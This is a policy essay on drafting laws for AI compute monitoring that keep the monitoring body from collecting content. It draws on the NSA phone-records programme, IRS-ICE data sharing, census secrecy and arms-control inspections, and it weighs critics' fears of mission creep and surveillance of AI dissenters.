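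The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no sign of bad faith in this, so harsher penalties would probably not have helped. The NSA later improved compliance by building its search tool to reject unapproved numbers, and most of the violations it reported after 2009 were isolated. But the tool did not control what data the phone companies sent. One company changed its own software without telling the NSA and began sending customers' credit card numbers. The NSA hid them from analysts, but six months later it was still receiving a significant amount of card data. The NSA also found nearly 3,000 files with records past their deletion date on a server it had used to move data to a new system.

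In June 2015, Congress left call records with the phone companies and let the NSA query them, according to PBS's *NSA deletion of call records raising questions* (2018). Three years later, the NSA (2018) announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the new law, because the companies had sent some that it had no right to hold and it could not tell which ones. The deletion covered more than 685 million records. The NSA Office of the Inspector General generally found that it had worked. Leaving the records with the companies had reduced what the government held, but nothing at the point of transfer reliably kept out records that the NSA was not entitled to.

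The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not find one case in which the Section 215 phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. A majority of the board concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, partly because it collected nearly every phone record in the country, and these could not all be "relevant" to an investigation.

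Judging a monitoring body only by the violations it finds would be unfair, since a year without any might mean that developers are obeying the rules. Auditors could test the body by arranging a few secret training runs above the threshold and counting how many it detected. The body should stop collecting any data that never helps to find the test runs and never changes a decision.

### What the body may receive

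The statute can either describe the permitted data in general terms or list them. General terms are convenient because technology changes, but the phone-records programme shows how broadly officials can interpret a word like "relevant". A closed list is safer if it gives the unit and interval for each item. The retention periods below are suggestions.

| Item | Unit and interval | Who keeps the underlying records | When the body deletes its copy |
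|---|---|---|---|
| Site register | Address, owner, type and number of chips, every quarter | Chip owner | Two years after the site closes |
| Compute use | Chip-hours per customer above the threshold, monthly | Compute provider | After five years |
| Declared training run | Serial number, dates, chip-hours | Developer | Five years after the model leaves service |
| Alarm from a meter | Site, time, yes or no | Independent custodian, for 30 days | After 90 days, unless a case is open |
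| Attestation | Hashes and a signature, on request | Developer | With the record of the training run |

The list also needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. US tax law protects "taxpayer return information", but in February 2026 a federal appeals court held that addresses alone do not count as such information and therefore "do not receive any special protection from disclosure" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*). A compute law that protects only "content" would invite the same argument, that expert-choice logs or message lengths are not content. It would be simpler to forbid the body to receive anything that is not on the list.

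Someone has to be able to change the list of data the body may collect. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let the head of its agency change compute thresholds immediately when delay poses a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This procedure is reasonable for thresholds but would be a bad way to add new kinds of data, because the agency would already have a month of that data when the permission lapsed. Additions to the list should require a vote of the legislature, or of the treaty's members, before collection starts.

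The body can enforce much of the list with a gateway, a program that checks each report and rejects anything that does not fit a fixed form. For example, a customer with 100,000 chips uses about 72 million chip-hours a month, so the field for the monthly total needs only nine digits, which is too short for a 16-digit credit card number or a sentence from a chat. The gateway should also reject totals below the reporting threshold, even though they fit the form, because the body should not receive information about those customers. Each provider's monthly batch should stay separate and labelled so that the body can delete a faulty batch without also deleting good records, as the NSA had to do.

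People will also offer content to the body. A developer accused of hidden training may want to clear its name by showing its code, and a whistleblower may attach users' messages to a complaint. If the body accepts such offers, developers will soon feel obliged to make them, because refusing will look suspicious. The statute should require the body to return or destroy the material unread, log its arrival and ask the sender for the same facts as metadata. Evidence of a crime is harder to handle because it should not be destroyed. The body could pass the sealed file to a judge, who would decide whether investigators may open it.

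### Who holds the raw data

If the agency holds the detailed readings, it can re-examine a doubtful case quickly, but a thief or a later government can also find all the readings in one place. Compute providers can keep the readings for rented chips instead, but companies that run their own chips could edit their readings before the agency asked for them.

For those companies, a neutral custodian is probably the best choice. It could be a public trust or an audit firm, as long as it sells nothing else to the companies it watches. It would store the meter readings for 30 days, run the approved classifier and send only the verdict to the body.

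Records outside the government still need legal protection. In 1961, the US Supreme Court ruled that a government agency could demand a paper company's own file copies of its census reports, even though the law protected the originals at the Census Bureau. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the next year. A compute law should likewise protect the custodian's readings and the operator's copies from subpoenas and other agencies' demands, so that the police can't go to the custodian for data they aren't allowed to get from the body.

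### From an alarm to an investigation

When an alarm remains unexplained, someone may have to look at code or data. The monitoring body should leave this to a separate office with its own head, staff and budget, which can apply to a court for an order. In a small country, ordinary prosecutors could take on this role.

The monitoring body would send the investigators a short notice with the customer's name, the dates, the estimated compute and the reason for suspicion. The investigators would tell the body only whether they had resolved the case, since any code or messages they sent back would put content in its files. They should also have no login to the body's register. Otherwise they could browse it for suspects, and the court would see only the cases they had already chosen.

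The phone-records programme suggests that judges can review requests without undue delay, which is the usual objection to court orders. For about six months after the violations of 2009, the court itself approved every number before the NSA could search for it. In 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 numbers, or less than one a day. A compute monitor with good follow-up tests should have far fewer cases. In an emergency, the statute could let the body pause a job for 48 hours while the judge decides.

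The court also has to hear more than one side. Judges of the surveillance court told the board that hearing opposing arguments would have improved their decisions on new programmes. The board recommended a panel of private lawyers, called special advocates, to argue against the government in important cases. A compute law could include such an advocate in the hearing for every content request, since the users whose messages are requested will not know about it.

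### Police, immigration and intelligence services

Other agencies will want the body's files, especially if they contain the home addresses and nationalities of customers' owners. In April 2025, the US Treasury signed an agreement to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE then asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million people and received more than 47,000 matches, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

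In February 2026, a judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by not checking that ICE's requests included the taxpayer's address, Fortune (2026) reported. Two days earlier, an appeals court had declined to restrict the agencies' information-sharing agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. In a later ruling on the procedure for handling requests, the appeals court kept a block on the transfers. It objected that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without looking at individual cases.

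The tax law protected people only after the IRS had shared the addresses. The lower court had also ordered the IRS to give notice before sharing more, under seal if necessary. The appeals court endorsed this because wrongful disclosures may be impossible to undo. A compute law could require such notice for any transfer outside the body. It should also ban automated matching against other agencies' lists, because a rule written for single requests gives little protection when a computer processes a million of them.

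US census law is a stronger legal model. It forbids using people's answers for anything but statistics and allows only sworn staff to see individual forms. Courts may not admit the forms as evidence without the person's consent, so another agency gains little by obtaining them. A compute monitor exists partly to catch violators, so its data can't be kept out of court entirely. But census law also makes an exception for prosecuting violations of its own rules, and a compute law could similarly allow its data as evidence only in cases about compute rules.

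*Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that Section 215 could not force the Commerce Department to hand over census forms. Section 215 covers "any tangible things", and the NSA was then using it to collect phone records, but the opinion found that such general words do not override the census law's specific promise of secrecy. The Justice Department's National Security Division disagreed, so the law creating a monitoring body would be safer if it stated that no other law overrides its ban on sharing unless that law names the ban.

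Congress can still suspend legal secrecy by statute, as it did for census records in the Second War Powers Act of 1942. The Census Bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to research by the historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson described in the Los Angeles Times (2007). In August 1943, the Treasury asked for the names of everyone of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C., and the bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Fordham University. The bureau had already provided neighbourhood figures that helped the government round up Japanese Americans for internment, as Scientific American's *Confirmed* recounts. Those figures did more harm than the list, although they contained no names. A compute monitor that publishes totals by district or type of customer should check how a hostile government could use them.

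The census also shows that a legal duty can remain after a technical safeguard is removed. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reports that a June 2026 order banned the Census Bureau from adding random noise to its statistics to protect privacy. The bureau still cannot legally publish figures that identify people, so it may have to publish less. A compute law could explicitly require the body to stop collecting data if officials remove the safeguard that protects it, and to resume only when they install one that works equally well.

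Intelligence services are harder to keep out, because they work in secret and may have people inside the body. In 1999, US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked among the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. A treaty can forbid inspectors to work for an intelligence service and let each country reject individual inspectors. Neither rule will stop every spy, which is another reason to limit the sensitive information inspectors can see.

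### Audits, penalties and remedies

Outside auditors need to inspect the running system, because the agency's reports reflect only what the agency believes about itself. The surveillance court relied on sworn statements about the phone-records programme, and several were wrong because the officials who made them had misunderstood the software. Auditors also need to send the system forbidden test records, which can be invented, and check whether the gateway rejects them.

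Oversight posts also have to be filled. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, when the NSA discovered most of the violations described here. Its chairman took office only a week before the first newspaper story. A statute could bar the monitoring body from receiving new customer data if the auditor's post stays vacant for 90 days, while letting it keep its site register. This would give a government that wants monitoring a reason to appoint an auditor.

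Criminal penalties make sense for deliberate leaks. Census staff swear a lifelong oath, and the Census Bureau's *Title 13* lists the penalty for breaking it as up to five years in prison or a $5,000 fine. The bureau's *Federal Law* gives the maximum fine as $250,000, because a general law on fines sets a higher limit. But the threat of prison doesn't fix a badly designed database. The NSA's violations were mostly unintentional, so the law should also impose consequences on the institution.

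Those consequences should be automatic. In March 2009, Judge Walton wrote that he no longer trusted the government to make sure its staff followed his orders, but he let the collection continue because officials insisted that it was vital to national security. Five years later, the board found that the collection had "shown minimal value". A judge who hears such a claim in secret can hardly test it. If the statute itself stops collection when the body receives content and fails to delete it within, say, seven days, the judge does not have to risk stopping something that might be vital. The body would then have to persuade the court to let it restart.

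The body should notify a company within 30 days of receiving its content by mistake, and the company should tell any users it can identify, because people cannot complain about a mistake they don't know about. A court could delay the notice during a live investigation, but not indefinitely. Few users would sue over a single message, so the law should set fixed damages and let organisations sue on users' behalf. A taxpayers' group, a business network and two unions brought the case against the IRS, for example.

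Staff are often the first to notice a problem. *A Tentative Draft* would protect whistleblowers generously, including with asylum, but its examples all concern hidden chips, banned research and false declarations. A monitoring body's employees should have the same protection when they report that the body has collected too much information, and they should be able to go straight to the auditor.

### Inspectors inside the building

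International inspectors have long had to check sites that also hold unrelated secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A country can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them but not take them away. An AI treaty could use the same rule for wiring plans and security layouts.

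Before 1991, the IAEA's narrow remit led it to miss a bomb programme in Iraq. Its inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre while scientists worked on the programme elsewhere on the site. The agency later drew up an optional additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A compute treaty should provide a route to undeclared sites from the start, because governments that discover a hidden data center will be unwilling to negotiate privacy rules. The IAEA has also struggled with leaks. Journalists regularly obtain its confidential reports on Iran, which go to all 35 countries on its board.

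The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most useful rules for inspecting a data center. Under "managed access", the host of a challenge inspection may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, much as the devices for warhead inspections show only a yes or no. It can have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

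In a data center, the host could switch off the screens and keep inspectors away from keyboards while they read serial numbers and trace cables. If 5 percent of the servers did not match the register, 60 servers picked at random would reveal at least one mismatch 95 percent of the time:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Logging off the computers would destroy evidence of what the chips had been doing, but inspectors could still count the hardware, and a meter outside the building would still have its readings. *A Tentative Draft* allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. It requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but it would be better to give the host specific rights, such as logging off, because nobody can verify how careful inspectors are.

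The chemical convention has weaknesses. No country asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because the request is a public accusation. The US law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Managed access did not cause any of these failures, but they suggest that a treaty should make short-notice visits routine, for example by choosing sites by lot, so that no country has to accuse another.

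### A checklist for a draft law

A reader can answer these questions from the text of a bill or treaty, without relying on its sponsors' assurances. The list and the gateway come first because no later clause can correct a mistake in either.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What may the body receive? | A closed list with units and intervals | "Usage data", "relevant information", "including but not limited to" |
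| Who can extend the list? | The legislature or treaty members, in advance | The head of the agency |
| What happens to unlisted data? | A gateway rejects them and auditors test it | Staff promise not to look |
| May the body accept content if someone offers it? | No, even with consent | An exception for "voluntary" disclosure |
| Who holds detailed readings? | The provider, or a custodian with legal protection | The agency, or a developer watching itself |
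| Do the limits cover copies and search results? | Yes, with the same deletion dates and access logs | Rules for the main database only |
| Who can order access to content? | A judge, after hearing an advocate for users | A senior official of the same agency |
| Can police, immigration or intelligence services use the data? | No, and courts may not admit them in unrelated cases | Sharing "as permitted by law" |
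| Can another law override the ban? | Only by naming it | Silence |
| What if the auditor's post is empty? | The flow of customer data stops | Monitoring continues |
| What follows an accidental violation? | Deletion, notice and an automatic halt if the body misses the deadline | Penalties for wilful misconduct only |
| What may inspectors see? | Serial numbers, cables and meters, with screens off | "All necessary access" |
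| Who can go to court? | Companies, users and organisations acting for them | Only the government |

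## Judging whether the limits will last

Even if a law passes every test on this checklist, legislatures can later amend it, and agencies can reinterpret it, in ways that weaken its limits. Several arguments against compute monitoring therefore apply even to a well-drafted law. These arguments are mostly predictions about how governments behave, and people debating AI policy online have developed them further than established civil-liberties groups have.

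The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center seem to have published nothing on compute monitoring. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee that EFF opposes the government's use of generative AI for mass surveillance. In *Your Questions Answered*, an ACLU article, John (2026) objects to secret deals to build data centers and to crackdowns on people who protest against them. Both discuss what governments and companies do with AI, but neither addresses whether a regulator should count chips.

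The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is an exception, because it commented on the customer-identity rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. CDT (2024) supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers from using American cloud services. But it argued that providers could not lawfully report customers without a subpoena or court order, and that a duty to report models with "potential capabilities" for cyberattacks might cover almost any large model. It also worried that providers might ask for a passport or green card to confirm that a customer was American and keep a copy in case of an audit, which could put journalists and dissidents at risk. CDT wanted providers to destroy these documents promptly.

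These objections all concern personal details and vague duties. A monthly total of chip-hours for a few dozen companies would avoid most of them, though Congress would still have to authorise it.

### Whether governments would choose the private version

Methods that check a workload without revealing it are mostly unfinished. Shavit, for example, presented his scheme for repeating parts of a training run as a high-level design with open problems, and warned that its guarantees might weaken if nobody could solve those problems. Critics add that a finished method would not help if governments preferred a cheaper or more revealing one. People would be subject to whichever system officials bought, so that is the system to weigh against the benefits.

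The texts proposed so far offer some support for this. The privacy clause in the Chip Security Act amendment does not cover the first year's mechanisms, and both treaty drafts let inspectors ask for copies of model weights. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that even when the UK government regulates AI, it repeatedly exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules.

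But governments have sometimes taken the more private option when it was the one that worked. In 2020, Apple and Google added contact tracing for Covid-19 to their phones. The companies controlled what the phones could do, and they had the phones do the matching themselves, so no government received a list of who had met whom. The British government first tried an app with a central database, found that it worked badly on iPhones, and switched to the Apple and Google design. Singapore's government ran its own system, and only its promise limited the use of the data to contact tracing. In January 2021, it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

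For compute, the more private form of monitoring is often also the cheaper one. Providers already calculate chip-hours for billing, while reading workloads would require engineers and secure rooms and would start a fight with every large customer. The critics' prediction is therefore much more convincing for a treaty that checks every training run than for a monthly total of chip-hours.

A legislature can improve the odds that the limits will last by building them before it grants the powers. For example, the duty to report could begin only after outside auditors have tried and failed to send forbidden records through the gateway. This would take months, and legislators frightened by a recent accident may not want to wait. But an agency that is already receiving the data has little reason to finish the safeguard quickly.

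### Cheaper and more scattered training

Critics also expect monitoring to spread because training keeps getting cheaper. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold fall each year, a body that wanted to keep catching every model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today would have to lower its threshold like this:

threshold after n years = 10^26 ÷ 3^n

| Years from now | Threshold in FLOP | H100s that could reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
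|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 44 |

After six years, the body would be monitoring small companies and university departments, and faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

Whether the threshold has to fall depends on what the government wants. If it wants to examine the most capable models at any given time, it can leave the threshold alone or even raise it. The compute used for notable AI systems has grown about fourfold a year, so more models cross a fixed threshold over time. If the government wants to prevent anyone from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold has to fall with the figures in the table. A law should state which aim it serves, because the second requires lowering the threshold with no natural stopping point.

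Training over the internet creates similar pressure, as researchers find ways for the chips to exchange less data. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread across three continents. Training it on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far below the thresholds in California and the EU but within the range that both treaty drafts would make developers report.

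Developers could evade low limits more easily than high ones by spreading training across many small clusters. The drafts don't require clusters of up to 16 H100s to be registered. If a developer linked 100 of these clusters, and slow connections cut utilisation to 20 percent, they could perform 10^24 operations, the drafts' limit, in about five weeks. Reaching 10^26 in 90 days would take about 4,000 such clusters, or 65,000 chips. Someone would have to buy or rent all those chips, and sales and rental records might well reveal it.

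Critics predict that if scattered training succeeds, governments will respond by monitoring smaller and smaller machines. The best protection is a minimum threshold in the statute that the body cannot lower by itself. For example, the law could exempt anyone who controls fewer than 1,000 H100s in total. That many chips can perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, so a regulator interested only in the largest models would lose little. The total has to include all of an owner's or customer's chips, or a developer could reach 10^26 operations by using about 65 exempt sites. Even with that rule, a developer might use front companies to stay under the threshold.

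An exemption this large would make the ban in the treaty drafts unenforceable. Anyone who wants a ban at 10^24 FLOP should acknowledge that it requires monitoring fairly small users.

### When the danger lies in how people use a model

Developers now let models reason for longer, connect them to tools and memory so they can work as agents, and compress them to run on consumer hardware. *Beyond Training* describes all three as ways AI abilities are moving from training to use. The compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and in Biden's revoked order attached no duties to inference.

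Chip-hours are better at revealing large-scale use than misuse by one person. A company that ran AI researchers on 50,000 chips for a month would have to report 36 million chip-hours of internal inference, which a regulator could hardly overlook. In Cankaya's example of a chatbot service, each chip answers about one request per second. At that rate, someone who asked a thousand questions about attacking a power grid would occupy a single chip for about 17 minutes, too little to show up in a monthly total.

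Monitoring each request might reveal it, but as *Beyond Training* points out, this affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. Checking identities would also be harder, because an inference rule would have to cover a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, whereas a training rule covers a few large customers who rent chips for months.

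The critics are right that this gap will create pressure. After a serious attack that someone planned with a chatbot, people will ask why a body that watches every large data center noticed nothing. Scanning prompts inside an enclave will then seem like a modest remedy. The law should state in advance that the body measures the amount of computing and is not responsible for detecting individual misuse. A determined legislature could still change the law, but officials would not need to stretch their powers to avoid blame.

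A compute monitor does not cover small models on home computers. Covering them would mean ending the exemption for small users, and that exemption probably protects privacy more than any of the technical measures do.

### Control over who may think with machines

A government could also abuse control over compute without reading anyone's messages. As AI systems do more of the important thinking, people will need access to them to run a business, organise politically or check what officials tell them. A government that decides which models may exist, and who may run them, could weaken its opponents without censoring what they say. Some opponents of a pause in AI development think the danger is greatest with a global ban, because a tyranny that captured an authority strong enough to enforce one everywhere might never end.

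A Montana law reflects part of this worry. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning computing resources, or using them lawfully, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. A state cap on training runs would have to meet this test. A duty to report chip-hours might not have to, because it doesn't stop anyone from computing, though a court could decide that a heavy reporting burden also restricts use. The law does not bind Congress. New Hampshire legislators considered a similar bill in 2026, but it went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

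Supporters of monitoring can reply that a body that only counts chips cannot decide who may use them. A legislature can preserve that limit by giving any shutdown powers to another body, under a court's control. This separation offers less protection than it seems to, because a government that later wanted to control computing could use the register to find chips to seize.

Without a register, however, the power would still be concentrated. A handful of companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and a government could build a huge cluster without telling anyone. If the register covered government clusters and the body published totals for each large owner, citizens could at least see how concentrated the power had become. Armies would object and would probably get an exemption, but it should be limited to particular sites.

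The reply is weaker for a global ban. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China monitor each other through a joint body, which seems less dangerous than a world authority with its own police. But a ban would achieve little if countries could easily leave or defy it, and the critics fear one that countries cannot escape. How to weigh that danger depends largely on how likely unrestricted AI is to cause a catastrophe, and neither side has a reliable estimate. The critics' argument is strong against a world ban enforced down to clusters of 17 chips, but very weak against a national list of large data centers.

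### Safety data and dissenters

In November 2026, the news report *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) said that industry groups had spent months pushing the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside dams and hospitals. According to Boguslaw, the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. Unnamed sources said the designation's main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics of AI.

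The published proposal is milder. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with its own lead agency. According to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, that agency would be CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Companies would have to report cyber incidents, and intelligence agencies would assess risks to the sector and share their findings with companies where the law allowed. ARI's recommendations neither request nor rule out collecting information about critics or users, so the claim about watching critics rests on Boguslaw's anonymous sources.

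Recent police conduct makes the claim more believable. In December 2025, an intelligence center inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned other agencies that extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centers. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin for *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. It listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, and its examples of worrying posts included a Facebook meme and references to the science fiction novel *Dune*. The center admitted it had no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the area.

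Federal agencies and local intelligence centers have written other reports like the Philadelphia bulletin. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of these unpublished reports on "anti-tech extremism," according to Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*. Many states have also designated data centers as critical infrastructure, and John warns that this lets prosecutors pursue domestic terrorism charges against protesters.

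The Philadelphia analysts were reading social media and needed no compute data for any of this. A body that held only records of large companies' chip-hours could not have told them anything about a protester. This is a good reply to the fear that compute monitoring would be used against dissenters, as long as the body holds nothing else.

The reply fails for records about individuals, and AI has made those records more dangerous. Guariglia points out that people used to be protected by the amount of work it took to track one person. An AI system can now combine someone's website visits, social media activity and phone location, and infer that the person attends a particular mosque. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026), who worked on the Snowden stories as a journalist, recalls that the NSA of those years collected more than it could analyse. Ball argues that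 only policy and budgets now prevent mass surveillance.

A monitoring body therefore cannot assume that dull records are safe because nobody has time to read them. If it registered everyone who rented a few chips, its files would include activists who run their own model to keep their conversations off a company's servers. Exempting small users from registration would protect these activists better than a rule against misusing their names.

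### Expiry dates and the next crisis

An expiry date makes a government argue for keeping a power, so that citizens don't have to argue for removing it. But this works only if people know what is being renewed. Congress extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act several times while the public knew nothing about the phone-records programme. It ended the bulk collection only when the section came up for renewal after Snowden's leak. A compute law could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it, and the auditors could publish their test results at least six months before the vote.

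Supporters of early preparation also argue that, after a disaster blamed on AI, a government without a careful monitoring method ready would resort to cruder ones, such as orders to hand over servers and chat logs. This is plausible, since the phone-records programme began soon after the attacks of September 2001. But that programme went on for more than 13 years, which supports the critics.

Each side may be right about different equipment. Even a frightened government cannot use a building's power meter to read prompts or seize conversations from a register of chips. A prompt scanner is far easier to turn to other uses, so the prospect of a crisis is a poor reason to install one in advance. A legislature that wants to be ready for a crisis should first prepare the meters and the register, which would be useful in an emergency and give officials little to misuse.

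### Signs that the separation is failing

A legislature is more likely to weaken the separation through a series of small changes, each with a respectable reason, than to abolish it in one vote. A system built for a narrow purpose can end up serving a much broader one. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) describes how the surveillance company Flock promised to read license plates and built a system that can track dissenters.

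New recipients may be the most important sign to watch for, because they can put the same data to new uses. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill under which developers could face fines of at least $100,000 a day for keeping a frontier model on the market while refusing to let the NSA test it. Testing a model does not require reading users' messages, but the bill would bring an intelligence agency into regular contact with the companies that store them.

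Privately held data can also be passed to new recipients. Chip operators already record each chip's power use, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes in its defence of location checks. A government would need only a legal order to obtain these readings, because the sensors are already in place.

An order to study further measures is an earlier sign that the limits may not last. The study itself collects no data from chips, but it gives lawmakers a starting point for the next bill. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Chip Security Act as first proposed would have required officials to assess mechanisms that could verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off.

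Any of these changes may be justified, so an observer needs a way to tell a reasonable adjustment from the start of something larger.

| Sign | Possible good reason | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold | Dangerous models now need less compute | How many customers does this add, and which model did the old threshold miss? |
| Smaller units or shorter intervals | A monthly total hid a short training run | Would a meter on the building have caught it? |
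| A new recipient | Two agencies are investigating the same company | Could the second agency get a court order for that case? |
| A new exception | An urgent threat to national security | When does it expire, and who outside the agency reviews it? |
| Longer retention | An investigation is still open | Why not keep only the records for that case? |
| A study of workload checks | Smugglers are evading location checks | Does the study have to consider options that need no workload data? |
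| A secret legal interpretation | Publication would reveal methods | Has anyone argued the other side before a judge? |

Outsiders can find most changes to the law in published texts, but they cannot see how an agency uses the powers it already has. The body should therefore publish each year how many customers are in its files, what kinds of data it received, and which agencies obtained any of that data. If the number of customers doubles in a year while the number of large training runs hardly changes, the body is probably watching people the legislature never meant it to watch.
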